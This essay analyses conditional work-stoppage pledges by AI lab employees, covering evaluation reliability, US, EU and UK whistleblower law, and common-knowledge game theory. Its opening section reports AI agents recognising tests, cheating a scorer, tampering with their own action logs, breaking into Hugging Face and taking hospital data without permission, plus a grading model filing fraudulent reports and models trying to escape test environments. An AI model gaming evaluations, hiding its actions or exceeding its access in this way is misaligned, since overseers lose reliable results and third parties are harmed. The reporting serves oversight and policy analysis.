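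### Tests that mislead the people who run them

A lab can also be wrong about its own model because the model passed a test it should have failed. Labs rely heavily on tests to find out whether a model will behave badly, but a test works only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In a thousand tests, the lab will see about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20, a rate of 0.2%. If the red line were releasing a model that misbehaves in more than 1% of tasks, the lab could cross it while all its employees believed it hadn't.

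Researchers can look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face break-in and found that the agents had often reasoned about how the test would grade them. This reasoning made their behaviour worse. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. An investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers by cheating (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents spent nearly all their remaining effort trying to get the automated scorer to accept the answers as properly obtained, including a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly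 to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents had misjudged the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had found an answer, so the attack didn't improve their results. The score would therefore have been a poor trigger, because it could count a cheated answer as a success and didn't show that the agents had broken into another company.

AI models that grade other models' work can also fail. In one of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission. The grading model did not consistently flag this as a problem, Forlini writes. In another incident, on 6 October, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. If a lab uses one model to check another, a signatory who sees that no problems were flagged has to trust both models.

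Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. When a lab releases a major model, it usually publishes a *system card* describing how it tested the model and what it found. According to Mills, the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reported that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete the task without escaping. The figure shows that the model will sometimes try to escape when nothing else works, but it doesn't measure how often the model would try in ordinary use.

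CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. For example, a model that broke in during 5% of test runs without them might do so in fewer than 0.05% of runs with them. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about the lab's own research, where the Hugging Face break-in began and where the agents were running without those protections.

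### A failed test and a dangerous model

People drafting a pledge therefore have to choose between two red lines. One is "the lab continues after the model has failed test T," and the other is "the lab continues with a dangerous model." A lab can cross either one without crossing the other.

A failed test is much easier to observe. It has a date and a result, and anyone who can see the result can tell whether the model failed, if the pledge names the test, the pass mark and the conditions. But a model can fail a test designed to provoke it and still be fairly safe in use, or pass because it recognised the test. The lab may also replace the test with an easier one, possibly for good reasons, since tests go out of date quickly.

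A red line worded as "a dangerous model" is closer to what most signatories presumably care about, and nobody can evade it by changing a test. But people who know a lot about the same incident can disagree about the danger. According to Mills, some people at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off and expected later disclosures to be less severe, partly because controls had improved. Other AI executives and safety researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour. Several hundred signatories would be unlikely to settle that disagreement in the week they had to decide whether to stop work.

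A pledge could make a dangerous model its red line and a failed test its trigger. It would then state openly that the test is a stand-in for the red line. The test would sometimes produce a *false alarm*, where the trigger fires but the lab has not crossed the line, and sometimes a *missed crossing*, where the lab crosses the line but the trigger does not fire. A signatory who knew this beforehand would be less surprised by a false alarm and have less reason to treat a passed test as proof that the model was safe.

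## What confidentiality duties and whistleblower law let an employee pass on

Suppose Hannah, an engineer on the evaluation team of a California lab, is one of 300 people who have signed the hypothetical pledge. A test works as intended, and she sees the result and learns that the lab has trained a model past level X without safeguard Y.

American law protects an employee fairly well if she tells an official or her boss what she saw. It protects her much less if she tells the other signatories, who have to know before anyone walks out. Even if she does everything whistleblower law encourages, the pledge might never be triggered.

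### The duties that bind her

Hannah will have signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined, promising not to reveal the company's non-public information. These agreements often prohibit sharing it with colleagues who don't need to know it, as well as with outsiders, so she could break hers by talking to a coworker.

The lab could sue Hannah, but firing her is quicker. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had fired said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whatever happened in that case, a single conversation could fit both descriptions. If Hannah warns a colleague by telling him a secret test score, she is both speaking up about safety and mishandling sensitive information.

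A *non-disparagement* clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong one when he left, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were still legal.

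California has since passed a law that partly addresses the letter's concerns, but lifelong clauses still exist. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff in November 2026 over legal limits on what they can say. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts remain in dispute. A pledge signatory with such a clause could resign when the red line was crossed and still be afraid to explain why.

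Hannah also has to think about trade-secret law. Under federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training recipe clearly qualifies. A test score might, since a rival would like to know how far ahead the lab is. It is less clear that a rival would gain from knowing safeguard Y was missing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover telling colleagues or reporters, and it may not help her if crossing the red line was dangerous but legal.

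Classification imposes the strictest duty. It wouldn't normally apply to the invented red line, but it could easily apply to one about military use. Revealing classified information to someone without clearance can be a crime, even if that person is Hannah's manager or a fellow signatory. She would have to use an official channel, such as an inspector general. A federal statute protects employees of defence contractors who report to certain officials a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but it gives them no new right to disclose classified material.

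### Whom she can tell in California

California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and is the main statute on Hannah's side. For an unclassified fact, her position looks roughly like this:

| Listener | What could forbid telling | What could protect her |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Usually nothing, unless the manager isn't cleared for the project | SB 53 |
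| The internal safety channel | Usually nothing | SB 53, which also requires large labs to let her report anonymously |
| The state attorney general | The confidentiality agreement, but the lab can't use it to block a protected report | SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law |
| A federal agency | The same agreement, with the same limit | SB 53, and securities law if the lab may have misled investors |
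| Fellow signatories | The confidentiality agreement, project clearance, trade-secret law and share-trading policies | Possibly labour law; SB 53 only if the colleague has authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| A journalist | The same duties | Very little in the United States |

The protections in the table depend on who Hannah is and what she has found. SB 53's own whistleblower section protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that nobody yet knows how many people that includes. It could cover everyone who works on information security or only some of the safety team, depending on how broadly the definition is read. Hannah's job should qualify on most readings. An engineer who schedules the training machines might not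 qualify, although he could be the one who knows that the run went ahead.

The section does not cover contractors, because California's legislators removed them from the bill. Labs often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, as LawAI notes, so the section excludes some of the people most likely to see a red line crossed.

Hannah must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping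 control.

A model that can do AI research on its own, with no system to monitor it or shut it off, might well meet that definition. But Hannah would have to connect a test score to a possible disaster, and LawAI worries that the difficulty of doing so will discourage people from reporting. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it offers little to a signatory whose red line concerns lawful military use.

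The second possibility is that the lab has violated the act itself. A violation is easier to show if the lab's published safety framework promised safeguard Y at level X, because the act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Any employee, including the engineer who schedules the machines, can report a violation to the authorities under California's general whistleblower law. Signatories therefore have a much clearer right to report a crossing if their pledge copies its red line from the lab's framework than if it sets a stricter one, although the lab can rewrite the framework.

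### Where a lawful report goes

SB 53 lets Hannah report the crossing to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. If she uses a large lab's anonymous channel, the lab must update her monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share such reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

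The news can reach the board this way within about three months. The section neither requires the lab to tell the other signatories nor gives Hannah a right to pass on the monthly updates.

SB 53 would let Hannah tell one kind of fellow signatory, a covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. The word "discover" in the statute might extend this to other members of an evaluation team, though courts don't seem to have decided how far it goes. If five of the 300 signatories had that authority, she could tell those five, but they would be no freer than she was to tell the other 295.

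The attorney general might do little with her report, even if it is lawful and correct. LawAI finds that the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless the lab has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these catastrophic risks.

SB 53 does help Hannah if the lab punishes her for reporting. Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can nearly always give another reason. Hannah has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment, and the lab must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and for her legal fees if she wins. The state can fine the lab at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is unlikely to trouble a company of this size.

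### If she worked in Illinois or New York

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its whistleblower section nearly copies California's but adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. Both laws require an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this channel as going beyond California's approach.

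Illinois law is weaker in one respect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates no private right to sue over violations, and retaliation isn't on its list of conduct that leads to a fine. A fired employee would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act. The new act is also meant to exempt employees' reports from public records requests, though it seems to cite the wrong section. Signatories couldn't count on getting Hannah's report from the state either.

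New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January, has no whistleblower section. Legislators removed the one in the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less because the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law protects an employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The practice can be legal, and there is no threshold of 50 casualties. Since 2022 the law has also covered former employees and independent contractors, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022) explains.

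Section 740 also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" such a practice. It might therefore protect a signatory in New York who kept part of her pledge by refusing to work on the dangerous model. It probably wouldn't protect her if she stopped all work for six months, and she would still need to learn of the danger from someone.

### Federal agencies and a listed company

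No federal whistleblower law is specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A draft of the wider Great American AI Act also contains AI whistleblower protections. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December.

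Grassley's bill would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that this is considerably broader than SB 53's test. But according to the summary in LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the reports must go to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss. The bill would make Hannah much safer, but it would not let her tell the other signatories.

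Federal law may already let an employee report a crossed red line if the crossing also misled investors. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had violated it.

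Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made this route more important for its staff. If a listed lab told investors that it had never trained past level X without safeguard Y, an employee who found out otherwise could reasonably suspect securities fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 would protect her if she reported it to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. This covers a false statement about the crossing, so it wouldn't help if the lab had told investors nothing on the subject.

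The listing also makes it riskier to tell colleagues. Securities law restricts the use of *material non-public information*, meaning facts that investors don't have and would probably consider important. A secret crossing could qualify, especially if several hundred researchers would stop work over it, and so might the plan for the walkout.

Courts generally treat passing on a tip as insider trading only if the person who shared it breached a duty for a personal benefit, which can include making a gift of the information to a friend who trades on it. If Hannah told a colleague only so that he could keep his pledge, she probably wouldn't meet that test. But a listed company will normally have its own rules against sharing such information, and her colleague couldn't lawfully sell his shares until the news was public. If she messaged all the signatories, that restriction could apply to 299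 shareholders who had good reason to sell, some of whom might have been counting on those shares to pay the rent during the walkout.

### Whether labour law protects word to fellow signatories

The best argument that Hannah may talk to her colleagues comes from labour law. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". A pledge to stop work together seems to be a clear example of such action.

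However, the Supreme Court and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, have tied this protection to "employees' interests as employees". Silbermann concludes in *Organizing for Morality in High Tech* that walkouts over the ethics of a company's business almost certainly fall outside it. In a 2004 case, the board ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting for the residents and not over their own working conditions. Signatories who stopped work to protect the public could face the same objection.

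Google's dismissals of activist employees in 2019 show how uncertain the boundary is. Google said it had fired two of them, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, for violating its data security policies. Fortune's *Google illegally fired two activist employees, NLRB says* (2020) reports that the labour board's complaint alleged the company had illegally spied on workers and had fired the pair to discourage activism. The complaint did not cover three other dismissed workers who had objected to Google's work for the US border agency, CBS News reported, but in 2021 the board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to pursue, concluded that those dismissals were arguably illegal too.

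Some scholars, such as Changfong-Hagen (2021), also favour a broader reading of the act's phrase "mutual aid or protection". Signatories could strengthen their case by connecting the pledge to their own jobs, for example by asking for a right to refuse certain projects or by objecting that the lab had recruited them with safety promises it then broke. No court seems to have decided whether a pledge about dangerous AI models qualifies.

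Even if a court accepted the wider reading, it might protect Hannah when she discussed the pledge with colleagues, complained about the confidentiality rules or planned a walkout, but not when she read out the test score. She could still lose her job for that, because the right to organise doesn't generally entitle employees to share an employer's genuine business secrets.

Some of the best-informed signatories have no such right. The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, among other things. It also excludes managers who shape company policy. The head of Hannah's team might see every test result and be unable to claim the act's protection for telling anyone. Job titles don't determine who is excluded, so a senior researcher who informally guides three colleagues may not know whether the act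 protects her.

Signatories also couldn't easily use a union to demand the facts. When a US hospital refused to give a nurses' union details of its data-sharing deal with Google, the labour board's lawyers supported the hospital in an advice memo because they thought the deal had no bearing on the employment relationship. Bouverat, who describes the case, notes that the memo doesn't forbid employees to withhold their labour over such a deal. But an employer can usually fire people for a stoppage that the National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect. That risk is serious for a signatory who has promised to stop work for six months and wants to come back, though it hardly matters to one who intends to resign.

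These rules may also change. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today* (2026) lists rulings the board may revisit, including those that limited how far employers could use workplace rules and severance agreements to silence staff.

### Telling a journalist

A journalist could inform every signatory at once, but SB 53 and the Illinois act don't cover disclosures to the press. Neither does Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had told a newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. Labour law also limits its protection for public criticism. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute.

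Employees talk to reporters anyway, usually anonymously, as most of the sources for November's article about Anthropic and OpenAI did.

European law gives more protection to employees who go public. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law internally or to an authority, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects public disclosure if the employee has reported the breach and nobody has taken appropriate action within the deadline, generally three months. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

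A confidential message to 299 colleagues doesn't fit this scheme well, because it is neither a report to someone responsible nor a public disclosure. If Hannah worked in Paris, she might be safer telling a newspaper than telling the pledge's other signers.

DeepMind's London staff come under British law, which may be the most useful for a pledge. It covers disclosures about a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. In some circumstances, for example if they reasonably expect retaliation, employees can tell people other than their employer and the regulators, as long as doing so is reasonable overall. The statute doesn't specify who those people must be, so fellow signatories could in principle qualify. A tribunal would ask whether Hannah needed to tell that many people, and how much she needed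 to tell them. No tribunal appears to have considered a case like this.

### Saying only that the condition is met

Hannah might try to alert the other signatories without revealing confidential information by writing, "I consider my condition met." Her message mentions no model, test or safeguard, but the invented pledge is public and has only one condition, so they would know what she had found. A confidentiality agreement that covers the company's information could plausibly cover a sentence that implies it. The risk is greater for classified facts, because confirming a secret can count as disclosing it.

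The sentence would reveal less if the pledge had ten conditions and she didn't say which one she meant. But if her colleagues knew that she worked on evaluations, and only two of the ten conditions concerned test results, they could narrow it down to those two. Being vaguer makes her safer but gives the others less reason to give up their pay on her word.

Some internet companies have tried something similar, called a "warrant canary". They regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret government order, and stop publishing it if one arrives. US courts have barely tested whether this is lawful. Hannah could argue that she was giving only her opinion, and the lab could argue that the opinion made sense only as a coded leak. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about who would win, and the lab could fire her long before a court decided.

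An employee takes less legal risk if she simply resigns. In California she can normally leave at any time without giving a reason, and a resignation doesn't in itself reveal anything confidential. But people also resign because they are tired, have made enough money or are moving away, so outsiders can't tell from a resignation alone that a red line was crossed.

She could also tell her colleagues that she has made a protected report, without describing it. They would learn more from this than from a resignation, but less than from the test score. SB 53 protects the report to the authorities, but nothing in its whistleblower section clearly protects telling colleagues that she made one.

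## Why signatories must know that the others know

Suppose Hannah ignores the legal risk and privately tells each of the other signatories that the lab trained a model past level X without safeguard Y. All 300 now know that the lab crossed the red line. They might still all stay, because each person she told doesn't know how many others have heard and doesn't want to be the only one who leaves.

Each signatory therefore has to guess what the others will do, and they are all guessing about her too.

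### Two muddy children

The simplest example of this problem is a puzzle that *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses to introduce the subject. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both answer no each time.

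Now suppose he starts by announcing to both of them that at least one of them is muddy. They still answer no the first time he asks. But then Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen that and realised that he was the muddy one. Bob answered no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time.

This is strange, because both children already knew what the father told them. But before he spoke, Alice thought she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. So she knew that somebody was muddy, but she didn't know that Bob knew it. The announcement made it common knowledge, meaning that both knew it, both knew that both knew it, and so on. Halpern and Moses point out that it wouldn't have helped if the father had told each child privately, which is how Hannah told her colleagues.

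Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of group knowledge. A group has the weakest kind, *distributed knowledge*, if someone who combined everything the members know would know the fact, even if no member does. Signatories would be in this position if three of them each knew one of the facts behind the invented red line.

Nobody can think through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows", so most people evidently infer common knowledge from the fact that an event is public. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 people cartoons of two library guards who see a student spill coffee, and asked whether each guard knew that the other knew, and so on without end. 89.5% of participants said yes when the guards stood in the open and could see each other watching, and 17.5% said yes when bookshelves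 hid the guards from each other. The 17.5% were mistaken, and a signatory who wrongly assumed common knowledge that a red line had been crossed might walk out alone.

### Two generals and a messenger

Hannah could ask each colleague to confirm that he got her message, and she could then confirm that she got his reply. The *coordinated attack problem*, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows why this might not help. Two generals are camped on hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They will win if both attack and lose if only one does, so neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

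1. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack yet.
2. B sends a confirmation, and it arrives. A now knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether A got the confirmation, and he knows that A won't attack without it, so B won't attack either.
3. A confirms that he got the confirmation. B is now satisfied on that point, but A can't tell whether this last message arrived.

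Each message adds one level of knowledge but leaves its sender unsure of the next. No number of messages is enough. Suppose that some plan worked with five messages and that no plan worked with fewer. Whoever sends the fifth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if the fifth message never reaches him. Four messages would then have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out any other number. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that any correct protocol for this problem guarantees that neither general ever attacks.

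### The electronic mail game

The generals act only if they are certain, but a sensible signatory might act at 99% confidence. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that players who weigh the odds can also fail to act together.

Here is his game with slightly different payoffs and two signatories, Hannah and Omar. In nine months out of ten there is no crossing. If there is one, only Hannah sees it, and her computer automatically emails Omar's. His computer replies, hers replies to the reply, and so on until an email gets lost, which happens to each email with a 1% chance. Each of them can see how many emails their own computer has sent. If both leave after a crossing, each gains 4. Anyone who leaves alone, or when there was no crossing, loses 6. Anyone who stays gets 0.

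- **Omar has received nothing.** Almost certainly there was no crossing, although there is about a 0.1% chance that there was one and Hannah's email got lost. He stays.
- **Hannah saw a crossing and has had no reply.** Either her email got lost (1%) or it arrived and Omar's reply got lost (99% of 1%, or 0.99%). It is therefore slightly more likely, at about 50.3%, that Omar has received nothing, in which case he stays. If she left, she could expect at best 0.497 × 4 − 0.503 × 6, which is a loss of about 1. She stays.
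- **Omar got her email, and his computer replied, but he has heard nothing since.** Either his reply got lost or Hannah's next email did. Again, it is slightly more likely that his own email got lost, which means that Hannah has had no reply and stays. So he stays too.

The same reasoning applies at every later step. On average, 99 emails arrive before one gets lost, so both players typically know that the other knows, dozens of levels deep, yet neither leaves.

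The argument requires that a player loses at least as much by leaving alone as she gains by leaving together. If leaving together were worth 7, Hannah could expect to gain about 0.5 at the second step, and the argument would fail there. Real people also wouldn't follow the logic through 99 emails. Most would probably leave after two or three confirmations if they thought the other would do the same.

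Still, the game's practical lesson is that the confirmations keep Hannah and Omar from leaving together. Suppose instead that Hannah's computer sends one email and nobody replies. She plans to leave if there is a crossing, and Omar plans to leave if he gets the email. Her expected gain from leaving is then 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 6 = 3.9, so she is happy to go. Omar's silence doesn't worry her, because she wasn't expecting a reply.

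This is close to what game theorists call *common p-belief*. *Beyond unison*, a paper on how people make music together, explains that a fact is common *p*-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes that everyone does, and so on. If *p* is close to 1, people can act much as they would with common knowledge. Signatories would therefore do better with one announcement through a very reliable channel than with many rounds of private confirmation.

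The announcement doesn't have to reach everyone at the same moment. The traditional definition of common knowledge requires simultaneity, which would rule out common knowledge in almost any real group. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) proposes a looser definition. In one of its examples, a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver a note but always arrives. The sender can then have common knowledge of the note's contents on sending it, and the receiver on reading it. So signatories can have common knowledge even if one reads the news on Monday and another on Wednesday, as long as everyone is sure to get it. The looser definition still doesn't give common knowledge in the electronic mail game, where messages can get lost.

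Meetings don't necessarily help either. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. In a compartmentalised lab, every team might discuss the crossing separately without all 300 signatories ever meeting together.

### How private signals raise the red line

In these games a player either knows about the crossing or doesn't. Signatories might instead all know about it but have slightly different impressions of how bad it was. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced *global games*, a branch of game theory that deals with this situation.

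Suppose that each signatory loses *c* if she leaves. She also gains an amount equal to the severity of the crossing, but only if at least a share *q* of the signatories leave. If she stays, she gains and loses nothing. Each signatory privately estimates the severity with a small error, say up to 0.1 in either direction, and leaves if her estimate is above some cut-off.

If a signatory's estimate is exactly at the cut-off, the colleagues who leave will be those with higher estimates than hers. Her estimate is evidence about the crossing, but she can't tell from it how she ranks among her colleagues. So she should treat every share of leavers from 0 to 100% as equally likely. *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty* (Morris and Shin, 2002) proves this and shows that it also holds for a finite number of people. With 299 colleagues, each number of leavers from 0 to 299 has a 1 in 300 chance.

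The chance that at least a share *q* will leave is therefore 1 − *q*. She is indifferent between leaving and staying when severity × (1 − *q*) = *c*, so the cut-off is

severity = *c* / (1 − *q*).

If leaving costs 4, the cut-offs are:

| Share who must leave | Severity at which signatories leave |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 30% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 70% | 13.3 |
| 90% | 40 |

If the severity of a crossing were common knowledge, leaving together would be an equilibrium at any severity of 4 or more, whatever the required share, because no signatory who expected the others to leave would want to stay. But if each signatory has only a private estimate and the required share is 70%, nobody leaves over a crossing of severity 10, even though they can all see that it is far worse than 4.

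The reason is that doubt spreads from signatories with low estimates to those with higher ones. A signatory who puts the severity below 4 stays whatever the others do. One who puts it at 4.05 realises that many colleagues may have estimates below 4, so she stays too. That gives someone at 4.1 a reason to stay, and so on up to 13.3. Morris and Shin borrow Douglas Hofstadter's phrase "reverberant doubt" for this. More accurate estimates don't remove the doubt, because everyone's estimates then move closer together and a signatory still can't tell how hers ranks among them.

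When signatories learn of a crossing only privately, it has to be more severe before they will leave, and this effect grows with the share who must act. If a pledge needs 90% of its signatories to leave, they would do so only over a crossing at least ten times as severe as what each of them would lose by leaving. An organiser who can't make crossings public should therefore prefer a plan that works even if only a small share of signatories leave.

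Common knowledge also has a drawback: it allows everyone to leave at severity 4 but doesn't guarantee that they will. Staying is also an equilibrium, since a signatory who expects the others to stay should stay too. The theory predicts that signatories with private estimates all leave above severity 13.3, whereas those with common knowledge could in principle all stay even at 20.

### What the formula assumes

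The result depends on there being some severity at which a signatory would leave even if nobody joined her, perhaps because a single resignation would be enough to stop something monstrous. Suppose that severity is 100. Someone with an estimate of 99.95 then expects many colleagues to leave regardless of what others do, so she leaves too. Repeating this argument lowers the threshold for leaving from 100 to 13.3. If no such severity existed, "nobody ever leaves" would also be an equilibrium. The result also requires that the errors in private estimates be small compared with the variation in severity between crossings, and that any public information be too weak to guide everyone.

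The last condition is doubtful in a real company. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* reports an objection that most situations where people need to coordinate also produce public information, such as market prices, that could help them coordinate. At a lab, seeing the first ten people leave might persuade the next fifty to follow.

The formula also gives the benefit only to people who leave. If a walkout made the lab safer, those who stayed would benefit too, and some would be tempted to let others walk out. This shared benefit could also keep signatories from solving the problem by comparing their estimates. *Global Games*, a survey of the field by Morris and Shin (2000), considers two players who can talk before deciding whether to act. They can reach the best outcome by telling each other the truth, unless each gains from the other's action even when she does nothing herself.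 Each then has a reason to exaggerate and to discount what the other says. So even if the law let Hannah talk freely, her colleagues might wonder whether she was overstating the danger to get them to leave.

Rumours could be worse than small errors, because nobody knows how reliable they are. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) gives an example in which players don't know how accurate their signals are and judge each choice by its worst case. In the only equilibrium, nobody takes the risky action.

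Experiments suggest that people do better than the formula predicts when their private information is good. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino paired up students, who could each pay 18 tokens for an action that normally paid off only if both took it. The payoff varied, and each student saw a private estimate of it. The theory predicts that, as the estimates become very accurate, students will act only when the payoff is above 36, twice the cost. With the most accurate estimates in the experiment, they acted when the payoff was above about 28, and with less accurate ones, above about 40. When they knew the payoff exactly, more than three quarters used the best possible cut-off, 18.

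The students were too optimistic about their partners when their information was precise and too pessimistic when it was vague. This is encouraging for signatories who have seen clear evidence, although students with accurate estimates still acted only when the payoff was about one and a half times the cost or more. The students also had the same partner for 50 rounds and earned about $30 on average, whereas a signatory has 299 partners, acts once and may lose her career.

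### What a conditional pledge solves

A conditional pledge removes this fear when it comes from doubt about whether the others are willing to act, because nobody has to act until enough others are bound to act too. Google and OpenAI staff addressed this kind of doubt between companies in their February letter, in which they accused the US government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. A public list of names helps with such fears. When OpenAI's and Meta's chief scientists both signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Fortune reported, employees at each lab could see that senior people at a rival shared their concern, although the letter committed nobody to leave.

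If a count of binding signatures is a pledge's only trigger, as in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, it solves most of this problem, because the count is public and each signatory knows that the others can see it. Signatories then only have to trust that the count is accurate and that the others will keep their word.

Suppose the pledge reads, "We stop work if at least 300 of us have signed and the lab has trained a model past level X without safeguard Y." The number of signatures can be common knowledge even if the training run isn't. Omar, who has signed, knows that 299 colleagues would leave if they believed the lab had crossed the line, but he doesn't know how many of them believe it. Even if they have all seen the same logs, he may wonder whether they think one unmonitored cluster counts as crossing it. He could walk out alone because his colleagues think the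 lab hasn't crossed the line.

Having promised helps somewhat. If a signatory would lose 1 in guilt and respect by breaking her word, she loses only 3 more by leaving than by staying, and with a required share of 70% the severity cut-off falls from 13.3 to 10. But with common knowledge, leaving together would be an equilibrium at any severity from 3 upwards, so private information still more than triples the severity needed. The problem would disappear if breaking her word were as great a loss to her as leaving, because she would then leave regardless of the others, but few organisers could count on 300 people who felt that strongly.

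The signatories could use the same device a second time and agree that nobody leaves until 210 of them have posted that they consider the trigger met. This would address the fear of being the only one to leave, and posting is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting, though it may carry some legal risk. But if only twelve people have seen the test score, the other 198 would have to trust those twelve before posting.

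## Which events anyone can see

If a pledge's trigger is a public event, every signatory can read the same announcement and knows that the others can too, so nobody has to trust a small group of colleagues about a test score. But most of the events a pledge could name would first have to be made public by the lab.

| Event | Who decides whether and when people see it | How exactly people can date it | Hidden fact it may stand for |
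|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | The lab | To the day | The lab has trained a model this capable |
| Release without the promised safety report | The lab, although the law may set a deadline | To the day of the release | The lab skipped its tests or disliked the results |
| Amended safety framework | The lab, with a legal limit on delay | To the day the new text takes effect | The lab expects to break the old rule |
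| Signed contract | The lab, the customer or a leaker | To the day, if someone reveals it | What the customer does with the model |
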